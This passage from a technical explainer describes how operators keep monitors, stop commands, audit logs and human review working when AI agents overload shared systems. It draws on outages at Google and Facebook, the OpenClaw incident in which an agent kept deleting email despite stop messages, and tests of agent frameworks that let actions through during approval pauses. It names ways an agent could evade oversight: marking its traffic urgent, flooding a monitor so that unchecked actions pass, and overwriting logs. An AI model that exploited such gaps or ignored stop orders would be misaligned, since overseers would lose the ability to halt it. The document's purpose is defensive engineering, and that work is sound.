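Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company was using this mechanism in December 2024, or whether it would have helped. The engineer writing on ahmet.im also runs Kubernetes clusters and gives administrators priority over automated programs, but expects the mechanism to help only a little in such an outage.

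The mechanism limits requests, but a server can also run out of memory or wait for its database. An exempt request skips the queue but still needs a working server and database. A separate API server for oversight would have the same weakness if it shared the agents' database. After its 2022 outage, Render moved the API server's database to dedicated machines because the database performs badly when it competes for resources.

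The mechanism also doesn't cover some long-running requests, such as running a command inside a container or following a log as it grows. Agents that don't need these functions shouldn't have permission to use them.

By default, other traffic can crowd out the health checks that each node makes on its API server. An administrator can exempt these checks from request limits, but because they carry no credentials, anyone who can reach the server can then send an unlimited number of them.

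### Priority on the network

Every order to a control plane has to cross a network, where it competes with the agents' traffic. A switch or router keeps packets in queues while they wait for a link. With *strict priority*, it always sends from the highest-ranked queue that isn't empty. A 10-gigabit-per-second link takes 1.2 microseconds to send a full-size packet of 1,500 bytes. A stop command in the top queue therefore waits about a microsecond at that link for the packet already being sent, even if the agents have filled every other queue.

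Strict priority can starve lower-priority traffic, because nothing else gets through while top-priority traffic fills the link. Operators usually prevent this by capping the top queue. On a 10-gigabit link, a 1% cap would allow 100 megabits a second, far more than stop commands need. Audit logs should have a separate queue, because an agent that prints gigabytes of output would fill the top one with its own log. A middle queue with a guaranteed minimum share of the link suits them better.

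Packets carry their priority in a field that the sender fills in, so an agent with enough control over its network traffic could mark everything it sends as urgent. The network has to ignore these marks and set its own based on where each packet came from, at the first point that agents can't control. Priority also works only on links whose owners have configured it, and packets generally lose it when they cross the public internet.

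#### Protecting a router's own processor

A router forwards most packets with specialised hardware, but packets addressed to the router itself go to an ordinary processor, which is far slower. Those packets include administrators' logins and the messages that routers exchange about which routes work. If a flood of other packets keeps the processor busy, administrators can't log in. Neighbouring routers may also stop receiving the router's messages, mark it as failed, and send traffic elsewhere.

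Routers can limit the rate of each kind of packet before it reaches the processor. Suppose the processor can handle 10,000 packets a second. The operator might allow 5,000 from known neighbouring routers, 1,000 from the addresses administrators use, and 500 from everyone else. A flood of any one kind then leaves room for the others, because the limits add up to less than the processor can handle.

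Agents can cause this kind of load unintentionally. A program that scans a network, as the DN42 agent did, tries many unused addresses. For each one, the last router on the path may have to query its local network for a machine with that address, and the router's processor can end up handling that work.

#### Separate management networks

Some operators build a second network just for administration, with its own switches and links. It connects to special ports on routers and to a small independent processor in each server, which can switch the server off even when the operating system has crashed. Engineers call this *out-of-band* access, while *in-band* access uses the network that carries ordinary traffic. Congestion on the main network can't slow out-of-band access if the two networks are fully separate.

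An operator who rents machines from a cloud provider can't install their own management network. The nearest equivalent is a small machine in another account and region, with permission only to stop the agents. This machine still depends on the provider's control plane, so it protects against the operator's agents and mistakes but not against an outage at the provider.

### Google's outage of 2 June 2019

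Google's network has a control plane, a set of programs that manage its routes. On 2 June 2019, automated maintenance began at one location, but the maintenance software also stopped these programs in several others. Google Cloud (2019) attributes the wider shutdown to the combination of two configuration errors and a software bug.

Google had designed the network to *fail static*, meaning it would keep working for a while with its last known settings if the control plane disappeared. It did so for only a few minutes before connections between some locations closed and traffic crowded onto the remaining links. Several regions became unreachable, and others lost up to a third of their packets.

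Engineers received an alert within two minutes, but they didn't find the cause and halt the maintenance software until 13:01. Google writes that the debugging tools failed because they had to compete for the congested network. The disruption also affected monitoring, so some statistics from that day were inconsistent. Google's backup plans worked but took time. They included sending engineers to secure facilities and lowering the priority of less important traffic.

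Google's network was already ranking traffic when this happened. In a statement quoted by Data Center Frontier, the company said its systems had correctly dropped large transfers that could tolerate delay to preserve smaller, more urgent ones. Google didn't say how the network ranked the engineers' tools, but the ranking failed to protect them, possibly because it went by urgency rather than importance. Such a ranking would treat a transfer of diagnostic logs like any other bulk transfer, even when the engineers need those logs most.

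After halting the maintenance software, Google still had to restart the control programs and rebuild their configuration data, which had been lost because every copy of the programs in some locations had stopped. The new configuration began to roll out at 14:03, network capacity started to recover at 15:19, and full service returned at 16:10. Google promised to store the configuration permanently, which it expected to make such a recovery about ten times as fast. An oversight process that keeps its list of running agents only in memory would also lose that list if every copy of the process stopped, and the list would have to be rebuilt.

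### Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021

Facebook's data centres communicate over a private network called the backbone. During routine maintenance, an engineer's command meant to measure the backbone's spare capacity disconnected the whole network. A tool that checked such commands should have blocked this one, but a bug let it through (Facebook, 2021). The tool was in effect a blocking monitor, and it failed because of a fault, not a lack of capacity. Facebook declined to give Communications of the ACM more details about the tool.

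A safety rule then made things worse. Facebook's DNS servers were in smaller facilities outside the data centres. If a server lost contact with the data centres, it was set to treat its own connection as unhealthy and withdraw the routes that the rest of the internet used to reach it. The rule makes sense when one facility has a problem, because users then reach another. This time every facility lost contact at once, so all the servers withdrew their routes and became unreachable, even though they still worked.

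Facebook's engineers had lost both the ordinary route to the data centres and the backup out-of-band network. Many of their internal tools also failed because they needed DNS. The company sent people to the data centres, where strict security made it slow to enter the buildings and hard to change the equipment once inside. The engineers could confirm the cause and restore the backbone only after these people had gained access to the equipment.

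Facebook hasn't explained why its out-of-band network failed. In *FB Outage AAR I*, a message to a mailing list about outages, Metz (2021) guessed that engineers didn't have the network addresses of the out-of-band equipment and expected to get them from DNS. Nobody has confirmed this, but it would be an easy mistake. A management network can have its own cables and switches and still be useless in an outage if people need the main network to look up its addresses or log in to it.

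Restoring services was also risky, because power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts and a sudden return of traffic could have caused new failures. Facebook, which had practised such restarts in drills, raised the load gradually and had no further widespread failures.

### An emergency route for stopping agents

To find hidden dependencies, an operator can follow a stop order from the person who gives it to the machine that carries it out, and ask at each step what else has to be working.

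| The order needs | How it can fail | A more independent choice |
|---|---|---|
| An address | DNS is down | Fixed addresses, stored where staff can read them offline |
| A login | The company's login service is unreachable | A separate emergency credential |
| A network path | Agents or an outage have filled the links | A management network or a second provider |
| A server to accept the order | Agents' requests have filled its queue | Reserved seats, or a program on each machine that can stop agents itself |
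| Knowledge of what to stop | The monitoring tools use the same network | A regularly updated list of agents, stored elsewhere |

The emergency credential is itself a risk. It has to work when normal checks are unavailable, so it probably bypasses many of the controls that restrict agents. An agent that found it could evict monitors or put its own jobs ahead of all others. The operator should keep the credential off any machine the agents can reach, limit it to stopping and inspecting workloads, and send an alert whenever anyone uses it.

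Stronger protection against intruders can also slow recovery from an outage. Facebook concluded that its physical security was worth the slower recovery, because the security helps every day and such outages should be rare. The tradeoff may be different for agents that can do irreversible harm within minutes, because travelling to a data centre takes far longer. Operators of those agents need at least one emergency access route that works remotely.

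After their outages, both OpenAI and Google promised that their systems would keep running for longer without a control plane. That is good for customers, but it also means that agents can keep working while nobody can reach the software that would normally stop them. An operator may therefore want agents to pause when the control plane is unavailable, even if web servers keep running.

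## How much capacity to reserve, and what to do when it runs out

A reserved server or quota protects a monitor only if it is large enough. The monitor has more to check when the agents produce more, so a reserve that is enough on most days can run out when their output spikes. The operator has to decide in advance how much to reserve and what should happen to actions that the monitor can't check in time.

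### Sizing a monitor

If the monitor is a language model, a simple formula gives the number of copies, or *replicas*, that it needs:

replicas = agents × tokens per second × share read / (reading speed × target utilisation)

The target utilisation is the share of time the replicas should be busy on an ordinary day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 agents each add 50 tokens a second to their records, and the monitor reads all 50,000. Each replica can read 10,000 tokens a second, so at a target utilisation of 50% it should read 5,000 on an ordinary day. The operator therefore needs 50,000 / 5,000 = 10 replicas, which together can read twice the usual load.

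Suppose the agents produce four times their normal output for 60 seconds, perhaps because a faulty update makes all their test runs print long errors. 12 million tokens arrive in that minute, and the replicas read 6 million. When the load returns to normal, the replicas have 50,000 tokens a second to spare, so they need 120 seconds to clear the other 6 million. The delay is longest at the end of the spike, when a new action waits a minute before the monitor reads it.

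For a spike of k times the normal load that lasts T seconds, with an ordinary utilisation of ρ, the longest delay is T × (kρ − 1). Dividing that by 1 − ρ gives the time needed to clear the backlog. The same spike has very different effects on reserves of different sizes:

| Replicas | Ordinary utilisation | Longest delay | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 140 s | 14 min |
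| 8 | 63% | 90 s | 4 min |
| 10 | 50% | 60 s | 2 min |
| 14 | 36% | 26 s | 40 s |
| 20 | 25% | None | None |

An operator who wants the monitor never to fall more than 30 seconds behind therefore needs 14 replicas. Basing capacity on the deadline and the worst expected spike makes more sense than basing it on the average load, but the worst spike is hard to predict. Google's *Managing Load* reports that before the game Pokémon GO launched in 2016, its developer, Niantic, tested the software at five times its most optimistic traffic estimate. Actual traffic was nearly 50 times the estimate.

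Two of the formula's inputs are easy to get wrong. The tokens per second must include the output of the agents' tools, which can far exceed what the agents write. The share read can also be greater than 1. If each check sends 3,000 tokens of earlier history along with 1,000 new ones, the monitor processes four tokens for every new one, unless the server has cached its work on the history. Google similarly warns against measuring capacity in requests per second, because the computing resources a request needs vary and can change with a new software version. Operators should count tokens or computing time instead of checks.

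*Autoscaling*, which starts more replicas when the load rises, helps with long surges but not short ones, because a 60-second spike may be over before a new replica has loaded its model. Autoscaling can also leave the monitor short of capacity. Google points out that when several services share a quota, one that scales up may leave nothing for the others. Agents that scale up first could therefore take the capacity that the monitor needs a minute later, so the agents' scaling needs a maximum and the monitor needs its own quota.

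### What companies spend on monitoring

Published figures for oversight range from about 1% to more than 20% of the computing they are measured against. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with Claude for dangerous content, had an overhead of 23.7%, according to *Exstill* (2026). *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that Anthropic estimated the overhead by counting the tokens the classifiers would read and write on 1,000 exchanges from real traffic. *Exstill* puts the overhead of the newer version at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The newer version uses less computing because a very lightweight check screens everything and passes on only what it flags.

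OpenAI's figures lie between these two and cover more demanding work. Its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. The company often starts a launch with strict policies and a lot of compute, then adjusts as it learns the risks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an OpenAI system that monitors training and evaluation runs in which models use tools. The system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though this varies substantially between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the figure reflects internal research. OpenAI also monitors all tool-using inference in the public deployment of its GPT-6 Astra model, but its *Safety overview* (2026)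 mentions only a "significant compute cost" for this.

For someone who runs agents, 20% is probably the better guide, because a monitor that follows a long series of tool calls and looks for theft or sabotage has much more to do than a classifier that judges one exchange. If the 20% is computing that the monitors actually use, a reserve with a target utilisation of 50% has to be twice as large, or 40% of the agents' inference. The idle half can run other work that the server can interrupt immediately.

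### Backpressure

Few operators will pay for a reserve that covers every possible spike. When the monitor falls behind, they have four main options, which they can combine:

| Response | What it guarantees | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Backpressure | No agent gets more than a fixed amount ahead of the monitor | The agents' speed |
| Staged checks | Every action gets at least a cheap check | Whatever the cheap check misses |
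| Sampling | Every action has a known chance of a full check | Most harmful actions that happen only once |
| Shedding by criticality | The most dangerous actions still get their checks | Checks on the rest |

*Backpressure* means slowing the producer of work when the consumer falls behind. Here, the program that runs an agent's tools counts how much of the agent's output the monitor hasn't read yet, and pauses the agent when that amount reaches a limit. The useful limits are between zero, where every action waits for the monitor, as with a blocking monitor, and no limit, where the monitor only reviews actions after they happen.

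If each of the 1,000 agents may have at most 2,000 unread tokens, the queue never exceeds 2 million tokens, which ten replicas can read in 20 seconds. In the fourfold spike, the agents reach their limits after 20 seconds and can then work only as fast as the monitor reads. Their work takes 100 seconds instead of 60, but the longest delay before the monitor reads an action falls from 60 seconds to 20. A runaway agent also can't cause a long delay in reading the others' actions, because it never has more than 2,000 tokens in the queue.

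The limit has to count tokens rather than actions, since twenty unread actions could be twenty short commands or a million tokens of output. If a single command prints more than the limit allows, the program can hold back the rest of the output until the monitor catches up.

Even with a limit on how much work the monitor has yet to read, an agent can do serious harm, because a single command can delete a database. The limit should therefore depend on what the agent is about to do. An agent can safely read twenty files before the monitor catches up, but before it deletes data or sends a payment, it should wait until the monitor has read everything so far and approved the action.

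Backpressure can also stop an agent at a bad moment, for example while it holds a database lock that the monitor needs. If the monitor crashes, every agent reaches its limit and stops, so backpressure fails closed whether or not the operator intended that.

### Cheap checks before costly ones

Staged checks run a compute-intensive check only on what a lighter one flags, as the two passes of Claude Code's classifier do. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a first layer that needed little compute rejected the vast majority of candidates.

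For language models, the test that uses little computing is often a probe of the monitored model's internal states. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the probe's score determines whether an exchange goes to a second classifier. The final verdict is then based on the average of the two scores. OpenAI runs such detectors on every token its models produce in monitored runs. The detectors pass possible problems to a series of automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of activity, each using more computing than the last.

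Suppose every action gets a light test that uses an amount a of computing, and the share f that it flags also gets a full check that uses b. The average computing per action is then a + f × b. If the light test uses 1% as much computing as a full check and flags 8% of actions, the two stages together use 9% as much as fully checking every action. If agents start misbehaving and the flagged share rises to 50%, that figure rises to 51%, more than five times as much. The operator should therefore size the second stage for the number of flags in an incident, which can be far higher than on an ordinary day.

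Reported savings can be hard to turn into a budget. According to *Exstill*, Google's probe passes about 8% of traffic to a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the combination is more accurate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. But if the flagged requests were of average length, having Flash read them would alone cost about a twelfth as much as having it read all traffic. Both figures can be right only if the flagged requests are much shorter than average or the figures come from different settings. *Exstill* also reports that the hardest part of Google's work was moving from short inputs to long ones. Anyone who monitors agents may face the same difficulty, because agents' records can be very long.

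The check that uses more compute never examines what the lighter check lets through, and each stage adds to the harmful actions missed. If the first stage flags 90% of harmful actions, the second confirms 80% of those, and a human reviewer recognises 90% of the confirmed ones, the system catches only about 65%.

When the second stage is full, flagged actions should wait, because they are the most suspicious. Raising the threshold for a flag would clear the queue faster but let some of those actions through. An agent could also fill the second stage by taking many harmless actions that look suspicious. Limiting each agent's share of the second stage keeps one agent from delaying the checks on others.

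### Sampling

A monitor that reads a random half of the actions has half the work. In the fourfold spike, ten replicas could read half of the tokens without falling behind. But the operator can no longer be certain that the monitor will read a harmful action. If the monitor reads each action with probability p, the chance that it reads at least one of n harmful actions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Anthropic samples much of its internal traffic. The rates below come from a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The last column assumes that the monitor selects each action independently.

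| Internal traffic at Anthropic | Share read | Chance of reading at least one of ten harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact tool calls by common coding agents | 25% | 94% |
| Model outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 40% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 2% |
| Everything else | 0.02% | 0.2% |

Sampling 25% of traffic is quite likely to catch an agent that repeatedly does something harmful, but sampling 0.2% will nearly always miss one. According to the same commentary, the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in traffic that it sampled at 0.2%. In these incidents, models that the UK AI Security Institute was testing acted against real targets on the internet, and Claude Mythos 5 took 17 such actions. At that rate, the chance of sampling at least one of the 17 is about 3%.

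Low sampling rates may still be enough to estimate how often agents misbehave, since that doesn't require catching any particular case. A monitor can also read more than the sampling rate suggests. About half of the tokens from Anthropic's agent programs reach one of its monitors at some point, probably because each prompt repeats the earlier history, so a later sample includes earlier actions. Seeing those actions late helps more with investigating them than with stopping the agent in time.

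An operator who samples actions during a spike should choose them unpredictably, so that agents can't learn which ones go unread. The operator should also keep full records of the skipped actions, so that the monitor can go back and read the rest of the session if a sampled action looks bad.

### Dropping the least important checks

With *load shedding*, an overloaded server refuses some work so it can finish the rest. Google's servers refuse requests when utilisation passes a threshold, and the threshold is higher for more critical requests. A monitor could similarly stop checking file reads when it is 80% busy and edits inside the project folder at 90%, and keep the remaining capacity for deletions, payments and network requests. The system has to set each action's threshold according to the tool and the agent's permissions, because an agent could describe a dangerous action as routine.

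Shedding creates a known gap. Reading files is often the first step in stealing them, and an agent could flood the monitor with work to get its file reads through unchecked. A simpler check is better than none, so an overloaded monitor could switch from a large model to a small one, or to fixed rules such as a list of folders that no agent may open. Google's services sometimes do something similar under overload, returning answers that are less accurate but easier to compute, for example by searching only a small part of the data.

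Clients also tend to retry refused checks, which adds to the load. If every client tries each request up to three times, an overloaded service can receive almost three times its original load. Google also limits retries to 10% of each client's requests, which keeps the load to about 1.1 times the original. By default, once a client's recent attempts reach twice the number the server has accepted, the client begins to refuse some requests itself, before they reach the network. The program that sends an agent's actions to the monitor could do the same, but any action whose check it refuses would still have to wait or go ahead unchecked.

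Shedding can also draw more requests to overloaded servers. Google describes a fictional online shop with servers in three regions. When one region becomes overloaded, its servers start rejecting requests, which takes very little computing. The region therefore appears efficient to the load balancer, which distributes requests among the regions, and it receives most of the traffic while the other two are nearly idle. A monitor that quickly returns "unavailable" could attract checks in the same way. If the system then let actions proceed, most of them would go unchecked while other monitors had spare capacity. Google's remedy is to have the load balancer count every error as more than 100% processor use.

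### Failing open against failing closed

Some actions will still get no verdict in time. For each of them, the system has to choose between certain delay and possible harm. Suppose a fraction p of actions is harmful, the monitor would catch a share c of those, each one it missed would do damage H, and holding an action costs D. Holding is worthwhile if

p × c × H > D

If holding an action costs $1, a harmful action does $100,000 of damage, and the monitor would catch 80% of harmful actions, failing closed saves money on average when more than one action in 80,000 is harmful. For actions that can do only $100 of damage, the threshold is one in 80. Since nearly all actions are harmless, this favours failing open for minor actions and failing closed for dangerous ones.

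The calculation can go wrong if the operator estimates p from ordinary days. Shortages and misbehaviour often have the same cause, such as an agent stuck in a loop, so actions during an overload are more likely to be harmful than average. An agent that wanted to avoid the monitor could also cause the overload on purpose, because if the system fails open, any agent can switch off the check by producing enough output.

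Failing closed has the opposite weakness, because anyone who can overload the monitor can stop the agents. If the agents answer customers or repair servers, that is a serious outage, and several people and systems could cause it:

| Who or what | How it stops the agents | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| A looping agent | Produces more than the monitor can read | A limit on each agent's unread work |
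| An outsider | Puts very long text where agents will read it | A cap on the size of tool output |
| A thief with a stolen key | Uses up the account's model quota | A separate account for the monitor |
| An engineer | Installs a faulty version of the monitor | A gradual rollout with the old version still running |
| The model provider | Has an outage of its own | A small fallback monitor elsewhere |

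With limits on each agent, failing closed usually stops only the agent that caused the problem, which removes much of the case against it.

Another advantage of failing closed is that people notice it. Failing open can go unnoticed for months, as it did at Anthropic, though the cause there was a setting and not a shortage. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the setting that disabled them also disabled the log of what they would have flagged. About 50,000 contractors had access during that time. Anthropic later ran another classifier over the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. If the chats had been blocked while the filters were off, somebody would probably have investigated on the first day. An operator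 who chooses to fail open therefore needs an alarm that counts unchecked actions and doesn't depend on the monitor or its log.

When agents restart after a closed failure, all the waiting actions may reach the monitor at once. During the Pokémon GO overload, players' phones retried failed requests at the same moments, which produced traffic spikes of 20 times the previous peak. Niantic solved this by making the phones wait longer after each failure and adding a random delay. Held agents should also restart at staggered times, no faster than the monitor can read their actions.

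A reasonable rule for most operators is to hold any action they couldn't undo and let the others proceed, provided the system records those for a later check.

### When the audit log fills up

That later check is possible only if the log has room for the records. The commentary on Anthropic's report describes a case in which outdated instructions led an agent on a sensitive computing cluster to start subagents with their permission checks turned off. One subagent deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes it meant to delete only its own, but can't confirm this because the monitoring system didn't cover these agents and left no record.

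NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53. Its control AU-4 requires an organisation to allocate enough storage to hold its logs for as long as it has decided to keep them. If logging fails, for example because the disk is full, control AU-5 requires the system to alert the responsible people within a set time and then take whatever further action the organisation has chosen. NIST's examples are overwriting the oldest records or no longer producing new ones, which both fail open, and shutting the system down, which fails closed.

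The ordinary text of agents' work takes up little space. At about four bytes per token, 1,000 agents that each add 50 tokens a second produce 200 kilobytes a second, which is about 17 gigabytes a day or 1.6 terabytes over 90 days. This assumes that the log stores each new message once. If it stores the whole prompt of every model call, it saves the same history repeatedly and can easily need ten times the space.

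Spikes again cause trouble. Suppose the connection to the central log store fails and records collect on a local disk with 100 gigabytes free. At the ordinary rate the disk would last almost six days, but a single agent printing 100 megabytes a second would fill it in 17 minutes. An optional enhancement to AU-5 calls for a warning when storage reaches a chosen level. A warning at 75% would give staff about 35 hours at the ordinary rate and four minutes at the faster one.

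It helps to store an agent's actions separately from their output. A list of the commands the agent ran, with times and verdicts, is small and matters most in an investigation, so it can have its own reserved space. The log can keep only the beginning and end of very long output, because the list still shows what the agent did. It can also record the output's length and a *hash*, a short code computed from the full content that can later show whether a surviving copy is genuine.

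When even the reserved space is nearly full, the agents should stop before logging fails. An optional enhancement to AU-5 also calls for a full or partial shutdown, or a reduced mode of operation, unless another means of logging exists. Another enhancement applies a form of backpressure, in which the system delays or rejects network traffic above a set volume so that the log can keep up. Overwriting the oldest records is the riskiest choice for agent logs, because an agent could erase the evidence of an action just by producing enough output afterwards.

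### Human reviewers as a queue

Flags that automated checks can't settle go to human reviewers, who can't be added at a minute's notice. Suppose 1,000 agents each take 2,000 actions a day and an automated check wrongly flags 0.4% of them, the rate Anthropic measured for harmless tool calls in Claude Code. That produces 8,000 false alarms a day. Five reviewers who each spend six hours a day on flags, at 15 minutes per flag, can handle 120. To stay within their capacity, the check could flag at most 0.006% of actions, including any that were truly harmful.

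Companies therefore filter heavily before a person reads anything. About 50 records a week reach the researchers who review Anthropic's internal monitoring, according to the commentary on its report. At 15 minutes each, that is a manageable workload of less than 13 hours. But the number of records depends as much on how strict the filters are as on how often agents misbehave.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what happened when a different review process fell behind. The company trains its models in simulated environments. Automated checks look for environments in which a model could cheat, and a person has to judge each one they flag. By spring 2026, staff were producing environments faster than the company could vet them. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to the environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of those in use, and reinstated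 the flagged ones only after fixing them. This backpressure on staff worked, but it came late and stopped everyone. A limit on each team's unreviewed environments could have slowed only the teams that produced too many.

Anthropic also found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. It doesn't attribute these mistakes to haste, and unclear criteria could also have caused them. Either way, a review queue can be short because reviewers are closing flags without examining them properly, so its length is a poor measure of whether oversight is keeping up.

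Reviewers should start with the flags where waiting could do the most harm, which usually means agents that are still running. They should spend perhaps a tenth of their time on the oldest remaining flags, which might otherwise never be reviewed. If the operator has to close flags unread, it should record them as unreviewed. Recording them as false alarms would make the monitor look less accurate than it is and could teach a future version to ignore real problems.

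OpenAI's monitoring system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the activity looks like a violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm. The activity should therefore be paused if the teams are unsure, but this can take an hour, in which an agent that runs a command every five seconds could run 720 commands.

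Even that requires people on call at all times. If reviewers work only office hours, a flag raised at 6 p.m. on Friday waits 63 hours. Agents that can do serious damage should therefore either run only when a reviewer is available, or pause automatically at the first serious flag until one is.

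## Stopping agents while the system is overloaded

When a reviewer or a monitor decides to stop an agent, the agent keeps working until the order takes effect. This delay, called the stop latency, may be a fraction of a second on a lightly loaded machine, but it grows as the load increases.

### From the first warning to a confirmed stop

Stop latency covers only the time needed to deliver and enforce the stop order. An operator also has to allow time to decide what to stop and to confirm that it has stopped.

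| Stage | What happens | What overload does |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding | A monitor or a person reads the warning and selects the agents to stop | Checks run late, and flags wait for a reviewer |
| Delivering | The order travels to each machine | It queues behind the agents' own traffic |
| Enforcing | Software on the machine ends the agent's programs and holds back its pending actions | That software waits for processor time, and slow tools leave more actions unfinished |
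| Confirming | The machine reports that nothing is still running | The operator can't distinguish a busy machine from one that never received the order |

*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stops agents on several machines after one of them has passed on bad data. In pilot runs, 99% of stop orders were complete within 187 to 329 milliseconds, depending on the site, so the system uses 400 milliseconds as its planning estimate. In the main runs, bursts of traffic raised the time for 99% of orders to as much as 2,299 milliseconds at the busiest site. Working out which agents to stop took only about 100 milliseconds.

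A planner that relies on the quiet-day figure may choose a stop that arrives too late. If a harmful action is due in one second, a stop order expected to take 0.4 seconds seems fast enough, but it will miss the action if it actually takes 2.3 seconds. Airlock therefore begins a selective stop by holding back everything the bad data may have reached. It releases the unnecessary holds only after every site has confirmed.

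The same experiments show why stopping the agent that caused the problem is often not enough. In a simulated household service, a faulty schedule misled an assistant that controlled a lamp. Blocking the schedule after the assistant had read it let through 13 faulty lamp commands per run, as many as doing nothing. Cancelling queued actions would not have helped much either in seven other test workflows, because agents had issued only 1 of 76 preventable actions when the alert came and would have issued the rest later.

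### The OpenClaw incident

A stop order can also fail even when it arrives on time. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people direct through chat apps. According to Yue's posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the inbox was so large that the program had to condense the conversation, and it lost the instruction to wait.

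The agent started deleting emails. At 6:01 pm Yue told it "Do not do that". A minute later she wrote "Stop don't do anything", and a minute after that "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

Published accounts disagree on how much the agent deleted. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a researcher who said the agent deleted the entire inbox. The commands in Yue's screenshot target only older messages, and AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* says the agent "reportedly tried" to delete emails. These accounts all depend on Yue's own posts, and PC Gamer mentions the possibility that none of it was real.

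A plausible explanation for the ignored messages is that they weren't on OpenClaw's fixed list of stop phrases. The program aborts a run when a message consists entirely of a phrase on that list. PC Gamer cites a reply to Yue saying that "stop" alone would have worked, and her screenshots don't show her trying it. According to release notes from OpenClaw (2026), version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list, which suggests that neither phrase worked before. OpenClaw's *FAQ* now lists all three of Yue's orders.

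By default, OpenClaw now passes any other message to the model at its next call. According to its documentation, this doesn't abort tools already running. Nothing suggests that overload caused Yue's problem, but overload would make such a problem worse, because the next model call could be minutes away. The program can recognise a stop phrase itself, without a model call. A stop button is safer still, since few people in a hurry will remember the exact wording.

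The FAQ also tells users to end background processes by asking the agent to run a command. This works only if the agent responds and follows the instruction.

### Actions that continue after a stop

Developers often build agents with a *framework*, a software library that runs the agent's loop and provides functions for pausing or cancelling it. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether six frameworks keep four promises that the names and documentation of these functions imply:

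- While a run waits for approval, none of its consequential actions take effect.
- A rejected action never takes effect.
- Resuming a run does not repeat an action.
- Once the framework has reported a cancellation or timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

The tests were small workflows of ordinary functions, with no model, that recorded when each action took effect. The table shows where actions took effect when they shouldn't have.

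| Framework | During an approval pause | Again after resuming | After cancellation | After a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no such pause | Not tested | Yes | After the deadline, but before the late timeout report |

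The approval failure occurs when an agent runs several branches in parallel, because the framework pauses only the branch that requests approval. If another branch sends a payment in the same step, the payment goes through while the person is still deciding, and a rejection comes too late. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions in the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause, while none of the 694 actions in later steps did. A faster reviewer would not prevent this, because the framework finishes the step before anyone can answer.

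Whether a tool can be cancelled often depends on how it runs. In several Python frameworks, cancelling stopped a tool that regularly returned control to the framework, but did not stop the same tool when it ran in a separate thread. Overload slows tools down, so more are likely to be unfinished when a stop order arrives.

Khan also tested four language models on LangGraph, using three tasks chosen because they tend to trigger the approval failure. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, or 18%. The count ranged from 0 of 300 runs with a DeepSeek model to 133 of 300 with GPT-4o. The failure occurred whenever a model requested the actions in parallel.

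These rates don't show how often the failure happens in ordinary use. On a customer-service benchmark that Khan did not write, models mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. But on five other tasks that each called for two separate changes, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. An operator therefore can't rely on models to act one step at a time.

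### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that has to release each action before a tool carries it out. Each request names the run and the action. The gate then applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse the repeat.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until someone decides.
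5. Otherwise, release it.

With the gate in place, no action got through during a pause in any of the 1,200 live runs. In a separate test on 20 customer-service tasks, the gate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each change and blocked none of the 20 legitimate changes.

The gate can also handle many agents. When 128 clients sent requests at once and the gate saved each decision to disk before answering, it admitted 11,984 actions a second, typically within 7 milliseconds. A thousand agents that each act every five seconds would request only 200 actions a second. But Khan measured this on a workstation, and the rates fell when the gate and its clients shared a single processor core. Like any other blocking monitor, the gate therefore needs reserved processor time.

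All this depends on every action passing through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to it, that tool can act without permission. To prevent this, the operator can have the kernel block all the agent's network connections except the one to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error. Shared files and other local channels need separate restrictions.

The gate also can't recall an action it has already released, and it doesn't end programs, so a cancelled agent may keep using processor time and memory even though its actions no longer take effect. During an overload, the operator therefore still has to stop the agent's processes.

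If no reviewer is available, held actions could wait forever. Khan added a *watchdog*, a program that rejects a held action after a set time, so that a late approval can't release an action that no longer makes sense. In a test with a half-second limit, the gate refused the action even when a valid approval arrived later.

### A report that the agent has stopped

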